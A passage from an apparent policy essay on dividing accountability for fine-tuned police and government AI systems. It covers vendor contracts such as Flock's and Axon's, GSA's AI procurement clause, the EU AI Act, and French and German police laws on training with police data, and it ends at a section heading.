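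Los Angeles had signed its own agreement in 2023 that let Flock use recordings and data for any purpose, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). Another agreement, from January 2025, covered 50 cameras that Flock lent the police after the Palisades fire. It made the police the sole owner of the data but let Flock anonymise the data and use it to improve its services. Gioino quotes a clause allowing "training of machine learning algorithms". The 2025 agreement had no provision for a data breach caused by Flock.

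The city's contract with Axon was stricter, making the police the sole owner of the data and prohibiting sharing. But officers used Flock's application to search the number plates that Axon's cameras recorded, and the department had no written agreement about what Flock could do with the plate data. The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission could not establish how much access Flock had. In July 2026 the department announced that it would not renew with Flock, but it was renegotiating less than a week later, according to Rogelberg (2026). Other Axon customers have had looser terms, such as those that enrolled them in product improvement by default in 2021.

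The argument from benefit is therefore strong against a vendor with Flock's February licence but weak against one that trains a model for a single police force and then deletes the data. On van Pelt's reading, the February terms also limited Flock's financial risk by capping what a customer could recover from it at twelve months of fees, even after gross negligence.

### What a host can see and stop

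In May 2025, Microsoft announced that its reviews had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with many of the recordings held in the Netherlands.

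After the reports, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. Brad Smith, its president, told staff in September that the company had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. Those records supported parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some cloud storage and AI services that the unit was using.

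Microsoft could see which services the ministry was paying for, but journalists revealed what the unit was storing on them. Microsoft could cut off the services but not recover the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and, according to its sources, planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft went on providing the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity.

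A vendor that fine-tunes a model for an agency should know more than Microsoft did, because it handles the training data and measures the errors. A company that only hosts a service can stop it but may not know that it should. Some privacy protections would leave vendors knowing even less. If police departments encrypted their data with keys that only they held, as the ACLU's Stanley and Yu propose, a vendor could not misuse the data, but it would also be less able to notice that its model was failing.

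### When the vendor had little choice

Vendors can object that they often lack the power this case depends on. An armed service may fine-tune a model on classified images inside its own network, so the vendor never sees the images or the finished weights. Privacy rules may stop a vendor's staff from looking at custody photographs. The vendor did not decide whom the police arrested or how clerks labelled the pictures. Its customer may have told it exactly what the model must do or, like the UK police chiefs, set the threshold itself. In the US, the government contractor defence sometimes protects a supplier whose design the government approved.

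Even then, a vendor can test what it sells. It can measure its base model's errors without classified images, and it can write tests for the ministry's staff to run after fine-tuning. With custody photographs, it can compute false matches for different groups without anyone looking at a face. It can also use the base model to find pairs of photographs that are filed under one name but appear to show different people, which would catch some of the clerks' mistakes, though not those involving lookalikes.

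A vendor that knows a setting wrongly flags Black people far more often than White people can also warn the agency in writing and ship a safer default that the agency can only change deliberately. If the agency then lowers the threshold anyway, it can no longer blame the model for errors that the vendor predicted.

The vendor's last option is to decline the work, as Microsoft eventually did. But another company may then take the contract, and the government may retaliate, as Anthropic alleged after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. A small company with one large customer may not be able to afford to refuse. It is reasonable to expect more of a large vendor, and to expect any vendor to refuse when its own tests show that a system will put innocent people in jail.

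A vendor that tested its model, warned the agency and was overruled has a good defence against blame. Its defence against paying part of the compensation is weaker if it kept the fee and used the agency's data to improve what it sells to others.

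## The case for dividing accountability by contract

A vendor that warned its customer about a threshold has a better defence if they had already agreed in writing who sets it. People who favour contracts would assign responsibility this way for every stage of the work. Before a project starts, the police force and the vendor know who will supply the photographs, train the model, host it and decide on arrests, so they can agree in writing that each answers for the part it controls. After a bad arrest, a judge or auditor could start from that document instead of piecing together who did what.

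A contract can also be much more specific than a statute, because it can name the model, the gallery and the threshold. A police force that wants the vendor to promise to answer for biased results can pay for the extra testing that would make that promise worth having. If the vendor breaks the promise, the force only has to prove the breach, whereas without a contract term it would usually have to prove carelessness. Contracts already settle much of this in practice, as the Los Angeles police's different terms with Flock and Axon showed.

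One difficulty with contracts is bargaining power, since a small police department will mostly sign whatever terms its supplier publishes. A central purchasing body can bargain for many agencies at once. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, tried to do this for AI.

### The GSA clause

GSA was following M-25-22, an April 2025 memo in which the White House budget office told agencies how to buy AI. The memo required agencies to settle in their contracts who owns data and models, and to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. They also had to permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. The memo exempts AI built into common commercial products, which agencies identify by considering whether the product is widely available for the public to buy and whether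 it has substantial uses apart from its AI. The memo also exempts national security systems, and the Pentagon negotiates its own terms with AI companies.

In March 2026, GSA published its first draft of a standard clause, 552.239-7001, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of long-running contracts from which agencies order. Contractors would have had 60 days to accept the change, according to JD Supra (2026).

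The March draft defined government data broadly. It covered everything the government submitted to an AI system or had someone create for it, including prompts and source documents, and everything the system produced, including answers, logs and synthetic data. The main exception was purely technical figures such as processing times. A second term, "Custom Development", covered any change a contractor made to an AI system specifically for the government, including models produced by training or fine-tuning. The government would own both, while the vendor would keep the underlying system and the base model.

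Under the draft terms, vendors could use government data and custom developments only to perform the contract, unless the contracting officer allowed more in writing. The draft listed training or improving AI models as a prohibited use. Read alone, that line might have banned fine-tuning that an agency had ordered, but the permission to perform the contract presumably covered it. A vendor that obeyed these terms would gain little beyond its fee, so the argument from benefit would hardly apply.

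After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a second draft on 17 June. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, GSA narrowed the clause to large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and dropped a licence for the government to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". It largely kept the terms on ownership of custom developments, the training ban and the duty to delete government data. Alston & Bird reports that participants at a public session in July complained that the definition of custom development was too broad.

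The June draft also gave contractors more protection. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a vendor would not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. The vendor would keep its "Background Data", such as a reference library that the model searches for answers.

GSA divided the work among suppliers using four roles from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. The developer trains the underlying model, and the operator hosts and runs it. The integrator adapts it to a particular use, for example by writing its standing instructions or choosing the documents it searches. The service provider delivers the finished product to government staff. Each role had its own flow-down clause, a contract term that a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors and suppliers. If a police force bought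 a report-writing assistant this way, four companies could each have their own list of duties, or one company could have all four.

Comments closed on 3 August, and GSA released the final clause at the end of September. It issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formally changing them. The clause took effect on 19 October, as *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported in advance. Contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA has promised formal rulemaking with another round of comments but has set no date.

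GSA dropped the four roles from the final version. Flow-down duties now apply to subcontractors that handle government data, whatever their role. Nvidia had asked for this, commenting that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor remains responsible for the whole clause, but only has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

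### The invented case under the March draft

The final version of the clause covers only language models, so it would not apply to the face matcher in the invented case. The March draft covered AI systems of every kind. It also applied to any body allowed to buy through GSA, which probably includes American police departments, because Congress lets them order information technology and law-enforcement equipment from the GSA catalogue. Suppose the force had bought its face matcher under that draft.

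Under the draft clause, the force would own the photographs, labels, candidate lists and search logs. It would also own the detective's confirmation of the wrong man, which the vendor could not use to improve its product. But owning the data would not make the force answer for its quality. The draft did not require an agency to promise that its data was accurate or lawfully collected. If a clerk had filed two people under one name, the force would not have broken any promise in the clause. The clause placed nearly all its duties on the vendor, so it only half carried out the idea that each side should answer for what it controls.

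The vendor would answer for training. It would have to give the force, on request, documents on the system's known biases, limitations and performance. If it identified a change that materially increased bias, it would have seven days to report it. But the draft asked for "existing commercial documentation", and a vendor that fine-tunes a model once for one customer may have written very little about it. The force would need to order an error report, broken down by race and sex, as part of the job.

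The vendor would also answer for hosting, even if it rented the servers from another company. It would have to keep the force's data separate from other customers' data, log every time its staff looked at the data, and report security incidents within 72 hours. Before retiring a major version of the model, it would have to make reasonable efforts to let the force try the new version alongside the old one for 30 days.

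The force would decide how to use the results. The vendor had to provide a means of human oversight, but the draft did not require an officer to look for corroboration before an arrest. The draft's definition of custom developments included "configurations" made for the government, so the force would own its match threshold setting even if the vendor's engineer had chosen it. To establish who is accountable for the setting, the parties would have to add a line saying who may change it and who must approve the change.

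An audit right lets an agency examine a system, its records or its training data, or test the system. The draft gave agencies one strong form of this right, letting them run their own automated tests on the live system at any time with tools the vendor had to supply. In the invented case, the force could feed in pairs of photographs of people whose identities it knew for certain and count the false matches for each group. An agency might not use the right, though, and it did not have to share any results. The force could find a serious flaw and keep quiet about it, as the UK police chiefs did with Cognitec's algorithm.

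A vendor that broke the March terms risked losing the contract. The clause itself specified payment only for the cost of shutting the system down, and only if the agency ended the contract because the vendor had failed to follow "unbiased AI principles". The final version caps that cost at 25% of the value of the affected order. Neither amount is based on harm to people, such as a man who spent a night in a cell.

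### Splitting a fine-tuned model

The March draft gave the custom model to the government and the base model to the vendor, but whether the two are separate objects depends on how the vendor does the fine-tuning.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the vendor adjusts all or most of the base model's weights, W, producing new weights W′ = W + Δ, where Δ is the set of adjustments. The government would own W′, but W′ is mostly W, so anyone who has the file has something close to the vendor's whole product. Someone with both sets of weights could subtract W from W′ to find Δ, but Δ by itself cannot recognise a face. Under the June draft, the vendor could refuse to hand over W′ by arguing that it reveals proprietary weights. The government could reply that the vendor was withholding government property, and the rules that Crowell & Moring describe do not obviously settle who would win.

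Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, makes the split easier. The vendor leaves W untouched and stores the adjustments in a small separate file called an adapter. A layer of the model might hold a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, or a million numbers. Instead of storing a million adjustments, LoRA stores two narrow tables, B (1,000 by 10) and A (10 by 1,000), and multiplies them to get the adjustments, Δ = BA. The two tables hold 20,000 numbers, or 2% as many. The government could own and keep the adapter without seeing the vendor's weights.

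But an adapter works properly only with the base model on which the vendor trained it. The March draft licensed the agency to use the vendor's system only while the contract lasted. Afterwards, the agency would own an adapter without a base model and would depend on the old vendor almost as much as before. The budget office had told agencies to avoid this kind of dependence. A better contract would name the exact version of the base model, place a copy in escrow with a neutral third party, and let the agency run that copy for a set period after the contract ends.

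Anyone who wants to test whether fine-tuning contributed to a false match needs the base model and the adapter in separate files, so that they can run the same search with the adapter on and off and compare the lists. If the innocent man appears at the top only when the adapter is on, that is good evidence that the fine-tuning mattered, although it does not show whether the force's labels or the vendor's training choices were at fault. The two files also can't be used to divide the blame by score, because each layer of a face matcher works on the result of the one before, so the final answer is not the sum of a base model's score and an adapter's score.

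### What deletion destroys

The March draft required the vendor to delete all government data and custom developments, including backups and "derivatives", when the contract ended, and to certify the deletion in writing. The rule protects people whose photographs the force should never have shared, or should have deleted years ago, and it stops a vendor from keeping a model it no longer has the right to use.

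It would also remove most of the evidence the arrested man needs to prove his case against the vendor. Because government data included the system's outputs and logs, the vendor would have to delete its record of the search along with the training photographs and the fine-tuned model. If police arrest him in May and the contract ends in June, the vendor may have properly certified that it deleted everything by the time he finds a lawyer in October. The force might still have a printout of the candidate list, but no expert could rerun the search.

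The draft did require vendors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, so that law enforcement could investigate. A bad match by a system working as designed would probably not count as a security incident. Even if it did, 90 days is far too short, because people have two or three years to bring a civil rights claim over a wrongful arrest in most American states, and six years to sue for false imprisonment in England. American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence when it should expect a lawsuit, but a vendor that never hears of the arrest has no reason to expect one.

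Similarly, deletion helped to end the travellers' complaint in the South Korean airport case, even though many of them would have wanted the deletion.

The March draft let the government tell a vendor in writing to keep the material. That would work if agencies used it routinely, but it leaves the decision to the body that the arrested man is most likely to sue. Automatic preservation would be safer. The vendor could seal the fine-tuned model, the matching base model, the search logs and a record of the settings until the time limit for claims had passed, and open them only on a court's order. The training photographs are harder to justify keeping because they show thousands of people who have no part in the dispute. A data provenance record, with each photograph's date, source and label but not the picture, would preserve some of the evidence while intruding less on their privacy.

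### The European model clauses

Public bodies in the European Union can start from voluntary model clauses for buying AI. A community of procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, published the clauses in 2023, building on terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. It revised them in March 2025 to fit the EU's AI Act. The full version is for systems that the Act treats as high-risk, which include many police uses of face recognition, and a lighter version is for other systems.

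The European clauses deal more directly with the person affected. The full version requires the supplier to help the public body explain to that person how the system reached a particular result, including the main factors and what would have had to be different for another outcome. In the invented case, the force could demand this explanation from the vendor and pass it on to the man. GSA's March draft required a system to summarise its intermediate steps, but only for the agency's benefit. The full European version also requires the supplier to document how it selected its data and checked it for bias, so South Wales Police would have been in a better position under those terms when NEC declined to describe its training data.

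The European clauses also assign the rights to each dataset, and the risk of outside claims about it, according to which side supplied it. This comes closer than anything in the GSA draft to making each side answer for its own part. But the clauses cover the model itself in much less detail. They leave intellectual property, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so they do not specify who owns a fine-tuned model. A public body could sensibly take its ownership terms from the GSA draft and its terms on explanation and data from the European clauses.

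### Suppliers with no government contract

A contract normally binds only the parties who sign it, but a modern AI product may depend on a dozen companies that have never dealt with the government. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out that the June duties would run through the entire supply chain. Pullin and colleagues add that some of these suppliers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

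Main contractors objected that they would have to make promises about work they cannot see. According to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, they typically have no view of an AI developer's training data or methods and could not realistically verify them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can answer only for what they control, and that most of them neither own nor run the model.

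Open-weight models caused the sharpest dispute. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and may not know who uses them. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties for these developers unworkable, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to exempt developers that host nothing. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers and to service providers that built and ran custom systems for the government. If GSA had accepted both the exemption and BSA's limit, a company could have sold an agency a standard service built on a downloaded model, and neither the seller nor the model's developer would have had any duties under the clause.

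Supporters of flow-down can reply that main contractors have some control because they choose their suppliers. A contractor that cannot get a clear answer about a base model can pick another one, or run its own tests and disclose what it could not find out. Flow-down is also already used in American defence contracting, where for about a decade contractors have had to pass cybersecurity duties on to subcontractors that handle sensitive defence information.

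GSA's final clause follows the same pattern, which is sensible for keeping data safe but less suited to dividing accountability for a model's mistakes. A developer can cause a bad result without ever handling government data, for instance by training a base model on too few faces from one demographic group. If that developer only published the weights, it has no flow-down duties under the final clause. The main contractor is accountable for the result but may know no more about the cause than the agency does.

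### Tillipman on procurement as governance

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, doubts that the government should rely this heavily on contracts. Writing about military AI in 2026, she argued that deals between an agency and a vendor lack the public debate, democratic accountability and durability of legislation. GSA's clause illustrates the last point. GSA rewrote it twice in seven months, and because the final version is a deviation, the agency can withdraw it without asking Congress.

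Politics can also enter a purchasing clause more easily than a statute. A clause about protecting data gained "unbiased AI principles" because of a presidential order against "woke" AI, and the March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Most of that language is gone, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worries that officials could use the phrase to shut out vendors whose content they dislike.

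GSA's defenders can point out that the public did have a say. GSA took two rounds of written comments, held a public session, and changed the clause substantially in response. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, but civil-liberties groups also took part. Tillipman herself proposed a test for when records of the government's use of AI deserve protection even if no single record reveals anything, and GSA adopted something very close to it. She welcomed the result but said much work remained. A legislature would probably have taken years to get this far.

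Her objection is harder to answer on enforcement. Usually only the agency can enforce the clause against its vendor, and an agency that relies on a system has reasons to overlook a breach. In Astra USA v. Santa Clara County (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let health centres sue drug companies for overcharging them in breach of pricing agreements with the government, even though those agreements existed to give such centres lower prices. A man wrongly identified by a face matcher has a weaker claim than the health centres had to be the intended beneficiary of a purchasing clause.

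A police force and its vendor could agree to publish their test results, keep the evidence until the time limit for claims has passed, and let anyone wrongly arrested enforce those promises. English law has allowed contracts to give such rights to people who aren't parties to them since 1999, though commercial contracts routinely exclude this. Neither the force nor the vendor has much reason to suggest these terms, because they would make it easier for a wrongly arrested person to sue them.

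## The case for settling it by statute and outside oversight

A legislature can impose terms that a police force and its vendor have no reason to offer each other. Both gain from the deal, but a person detained as a result had no part in negotiating it. People who favour statute therefore argue that legislators should decide who owes that person what, and that a body independent of both parties should enforce it.

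Aviation already has roughly this kind of outside oversight. An airline and an aircraft maker divide the work by contract, but a regulator decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and independent investigators examine crashes. A statute can also bind companies that never signed a government contract, such as the developer of a downloaded model. It gives a town with a small police department the same protection as a city with good lawyers, and it still applies after a contract ends.

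### How responsibility gets lost

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what that person caused and knew. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that can punish people for things they could not have known, and blaming the whole organisation, because that lets individuals off.

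Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the idea to software. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its maker had reused old code, removed the hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models, and told hospitals that overdoses were impossible, so one programmer's bug alone does not explain the injuries. Nissenbaum also worried that people treat bugs as inevitable and hold nobody responsible for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, finds the same habit in machine learning, where a developer can blame a wrong answer on the error rate that every statistical model has.

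Thompson was writing about people inside one government. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), study separate companies linked by flows of data. They describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. In the invented case, the force knows the vendor, and the vendor knows its cloud host, but perhaps neither knows who labelled the pictures behind the base model. Researchers often know little more. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes the scarcity of evidence on which organisations supply which.

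Cobbe has also worked on a partial remedy called reviewability. As *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* describes it, everyone involved would record "contextually appropriate information" at each stage, starting with the decision to use an algorithm. A police force would have to record why it wanted a face matcher as well as how the model performed. Legislators would still have to make the companies keep those records.

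Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a problem that records cannot solve. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible because they could have foreseen what the machine would do. When a machine learns from experience, they cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour, so Matthias thought it wrong to hold them responsible for it. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

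Critics reply that such gaps come from weak law or a lack of will, not from the technology. The law already holds people responsible for things they cannot predict. If a tiger escapes and bites someone, its keeper is liable even if the cage was carefully locked. A face matcher is also more predictable than the machines that worried Matthias, because its weights usually stay fixed between updates. Although nobody could have known that this man would top this list, anyone who tested the model could have estimated how often it would return an innocent person. The National Physical Laboratory produced such figures for Cognitec's algorithm. On this view, nobody is responsible in the invented case only if nobody had a duty to run the test or act on the results.

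Part of Matthias's argument still holds, because a law can make someone pay without making anyone blameworthy. That hardly weakens the case for statute, since legislators can still decide who must explain, repair and compensate. The critics' point about the will to enforce the law is a stronger objection. UK police chiefs already had an equality duty when they went back to the lower match threshold, and a new statute may go unenforced for the same reasons.

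If nobody assigns responsibility in advance, it tends to fall on whoever was closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave that name to the way people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system", in EPIC's summary. Elish's cases include the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height reacted wrongly. AIhub adds that people in this position also prevent most failures by quietly correcting the machine, which gets the credit.

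The detective in the invented case could be a moral crumple zone. If the force gave the detective a ranked list of faces, a heavy caseload and no training, much of the blame belongs higher up. A detective who was free to look for corroboration but did not bother has less of an excuse. Legislators can also create crumple zones by requiring a person to check every result without making sure the person has the time and information to disagree with it.

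### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides most duties between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include most software that identifies people from a distance by comparing their faces with a database. If the invented police force were in the EU, the vendor would be the provider and the force would be the deployer.

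Article 10 requires the provider to use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also know where the data came from, why any personal data in it was originally collected, how it was labelled and cleaned, and what biases it may contain. Article 10 does not relax these duties when the customer supplies the data. The vendor could not simply blame a police clerk for filing two people under one name, because it should have looked for such mistakes before training on the photographs.

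Article 26 requires the deployer, here the police force, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Its officers may not make a decision that harms someone based solely on a face search. Another article normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police. Searching for a known suspect generally needs approval from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours. The detective's search would probably not need approval, because the Act exempts the first attempt to identify a suspect using evidence of a crime.

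The deployer is also responsible for input data, to the extent that it controls that data. The Act defines input data as what a system uses to produce an output, such as the still from the shop's camera. The photographs that the force handed over for training are not input data, so the Act does not require the force, as a deployer, to check them. Article 25 requires a written agreement between a provider and the suppliers of its tools, services and components, but it does not mention datasets. Data protection law fills some of the gap, since the EU's 2016 directive on police data requires police to take reasonable steps not to pass on inaccurate personal data.

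Article 25 also makes a deployer the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another AI system to a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. If the force's own technicians fine-tune the face matcher after the force buys it, and that counts as a substantial modification, the force takes over the provider's duties, including applying Article 10's rules to its own photographs. The vendor is no longer the provider of that version, but it must still supply information and technical access.

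A vendor that had planned for customers to retrain the model and had assessed the likely effects would probably remain the provider and keep its duties. Oddly, a vendor that ignored the possibility might pass those duties to the customer. The match threshold raises a similar problem. A force that sets it within the range in the vendor's instructions is only a deployer, but one that sets it well below that range has broken the instructions and arguably modified the system.

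The arrested man would have a right to have the force explain what part the system played in its decision, subject to exceptions in other laws. He could also complain to a regulator. The Act does not provide compensation, so he would have to claim it under other laws, such as the EU's rules on product liability. A vendor that breached its duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

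None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like this one. Under the Act as passed in 2024, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The postponement shows that statutes can be changed too, although their supporters criticise purchasing rules for being easy to change, as Tillipman does.

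### France's law on video surveillance

The AI Act assumes that a provider may lawfully hold its training data. National law largely determines whether a company may receive police data for training. Article 10 of France's law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed an experiment in which software searched live camera and drone footage of large events for signs of danger, such as crowd surges or abandoned objects. The same law dealt with the software's training data and prohibited face recognition.

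The state could develop the software itself, commission it or buy it. An outside company had to hand over full technical documentation and guarantee that it would help correct errors and bias. The law let the state use a sample of footage as training data, but made the state responsible for choosing relevant, adequate and representative images. The state could use each image for at most twelve months after filming, and had to destroy all the images when the experiment ended.

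France therefore made the public body that supplies the pictures responsible for choosing them, a duty that the EU's Act leaves out. If the software later missed a collapse in a crowd because the sample contained only daytime footage, the interior ministry could not say that selecting the footage was the vendor's job. The vendor would still have to show that it had trained and tested the model properly.

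The experiment has outlived the event it was for. Opposition members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, point out that it was supposed to end in March 2025 and the government then sought to extend it to the end of 2027. They think ministers always meant to make it permanent. A later amendment proposed moving the end date from 2027 to 2030. According to another opposition amendment, the bill for the first extension would also have let more people see the software's alerts. That amendment cites UN experts who asked in March 2025 for an impartial review of the surveillance at the Paris games.

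This is a fair complaint about temporary powers. But the end dates did force ministers to return to parliament, and by then evaluations by an official committee and by two members of parliament had been published, according to a committee debate in the Assemblée nationale. A police force that renews a vendor's contract rarely has to defend it in public.

### German police laws

The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) added section 57a to the state's police act and came into force on 3 December 2025. Section 57a lets police use personal data they already hold to develop, train, test and monitor software if they need to, for example because anonymising the data would take disproportionate effort. It excludes data from the covert surveillance of homes and requires police to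 make sure that discriminatory algorithms neither emerge nor come into use.

The law allows transfers of the data to "non-public" bodies, including private companies, if the recipient proves that the people handling it are officials or have formally sworn secrecy. A vendor's engineers could therefore be prosecuted for leaking a photograph. But section 57a contains no rule on whether the vendor may use the trained weights for other customers, how long it may keep the data, or who is responsible for mistakes in the labels. Police must keep the method traceable only "as far as technically possible", so a vendor could argue that traceability is not possible.

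The same law treats another police power much more strictly. Section 47a lets officers search and combine police databases on an analysis platform, but they must consult the state's data protection commissioner before setting one up. The interior ministry must also report on the platform's use to a parliamentary committee at least every three months and publish yearly figures. None of these provisions covers training under section 57a, though general data protection law still applies. Legislators evidently knew how to require outside oversight but required less of it for training, perhaps because training a model seems less intrusive than searching for a named person.

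Hamburg adopted its own rule, section 37a of its police data act, in January 2025. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the annual report of the city's data protection regulator, describes the first project. Police use software on the cameras in two squares to detect movements that may signal danger, and officers decide what to do about each alert. The model was originally trained on footage from Mannheim, a city in Baden-Württemberg. In Hamburg it produced many alerts where officers could see no danger, so the police decided to train it on local footage.

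Hamburg police officers pick out useful clips, such as those showing false alerts or unusual weather, and send them to the Fraunhofer institute IOSB, which develops and runs the software. Fraunhofer is a non-profit research organisation, though legally a private association. They sent the first clips on 8 January 2026. The police have no access to the data that IOSB holds, so they depend on the institute to find out which clips influenced the model. Bad alerts could come from Hamburg's clips, Mannheim's clips or the institute's own choices, and the Hamburg police controlled only their own clips.

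Before the training began, the regulator examined the project's security, storage and potential for discrimination, and had no serious objections. It accepted the institute's explanation that nobody could in practice reconstruct the Hamburg footage from the trained model, since the footage made up a tiny share of the training data. It also obtained a promise that signs with QR codes would tell passers-by about the project. This oversight concerned the privacy of the people in the footage. The regulator did not decide who would be accountable if the retrained software sent officers after the wrong person.

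Berlin had more trouble with its version. In November 2025, after lawmakers revised their draft rule on training and testing AI with police data, the city's data protection regulator, BlnBDI (2025), wrote that the text was still unclear and did not resolve its concerns. Jonas Botta, in *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the city's parliament, examined whether training complies with the EU rule against police reusing data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. A photograph taken to identify a suspect serves a different purpose when it is used to train a product.

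### Whether overseers can do the job

Governments usually propose police laws because the police want new powers, which weakens the argument that legislators will protect people whom the force and the vendor ignore. Section 57a mostly grants permission. GFF thinks recent federal drafts are meant to let German security agencies use companies such as PimEyes, whose face-search service GFF considers incompatible with EU law and fundamental rights. Courts can check such laws, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did in 2023 when it found the rules on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional because they set too few limits.

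Even a careful statute may not settle how a system behaves. The hackers' association CCC argues that Hesse's police law could permit two programs that work in fundamentally different ways. Configuration, training, updates and the vendor's decisions determine which data a program links, how much weight it gives them and what counts as a match. Legislators could not sensibly write a match threshold into a statute, since the right number changes with every new model. But they could require someone to publish and justify the threshold, which would have exposed the secrecy around the UK's.

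Overseers also need information and staff. The Hamburg regulator received the documents it needed only after repeated requests and long delays, and did not have a full picture until August 2025, seven months after the law passed. It writes that regulators have limited capacity and a rising number of complaints, and suggests that one state's regulator could check a shared system for the others. In France, police had used video analysis software from the company BriefCam for about eight years before the news site Disclose reported in 2023 that it included face recognition. The data protection regulator, CNIL, investigated only after that report, and in December 2024 ordered the interior ministry to comply with the law. The ICO was also late to learn of the bias in the UK's face searches.

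Secrecy also makes oversight harder. When a police force is itself the provider of a face-recognition system, the AI Act requires the technical documentation to stay on police premises, and only regulatory staff with the right security clearance may read it. A regulator without cleared engineers cannot carry out a meaningful check, even though the law allows one. Supporters of statute can fairly reply that legislators could fund cleared engineers, and that a regulator with three of them could do more than fifty forces with none.

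More money would not help where the law does not apply. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them. A system sold to both soldiers and police remains covered, and an army's model comes under the Act if a police force starts using it. But if a vendor fine-tunes a model on battlefield imagery and supplies it only to an army, the Act's duties for providers and deployers do not apply, including those in Article 10, although the model's mistakes can kill people. The EU's governments kept this field for themselves, partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

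International law still applies to such a model, and national parliaments could legislate for it, though few have done so in any detail. For now, the person on the bus depends mainly on the ministry's legal review and whatever terms it agreed with its vendor. Supporters of a statute consider these arrangements inadequate for a man who spent one night in a cell.

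## Can a model's behaviour be traced to the government's data?

A ministry reviewing a bad strike and a lawyer acting for the arrested man would both ask why the model was wrong, and every way of dividing accountability eventually needs an answer. A contract that makes each side responsible for its own part is of little use unless someone can tell whose part failed. A vendor accused under the EU's AI Act of missing errors in its training data will reply that the errors made no difference. Even a police force that compensates the man in full will want to know whether to correct its files or recover the money from its supplier.

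When a system only looks up government data, as in the search that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest, investigators can check whether a photograph was in the gallery. Data used for training is harder to trace, because each photograph slightly changes a very large number of weights and nobody can find the photograph by inspecting the finished model.

### How a small dataset spreads through a model

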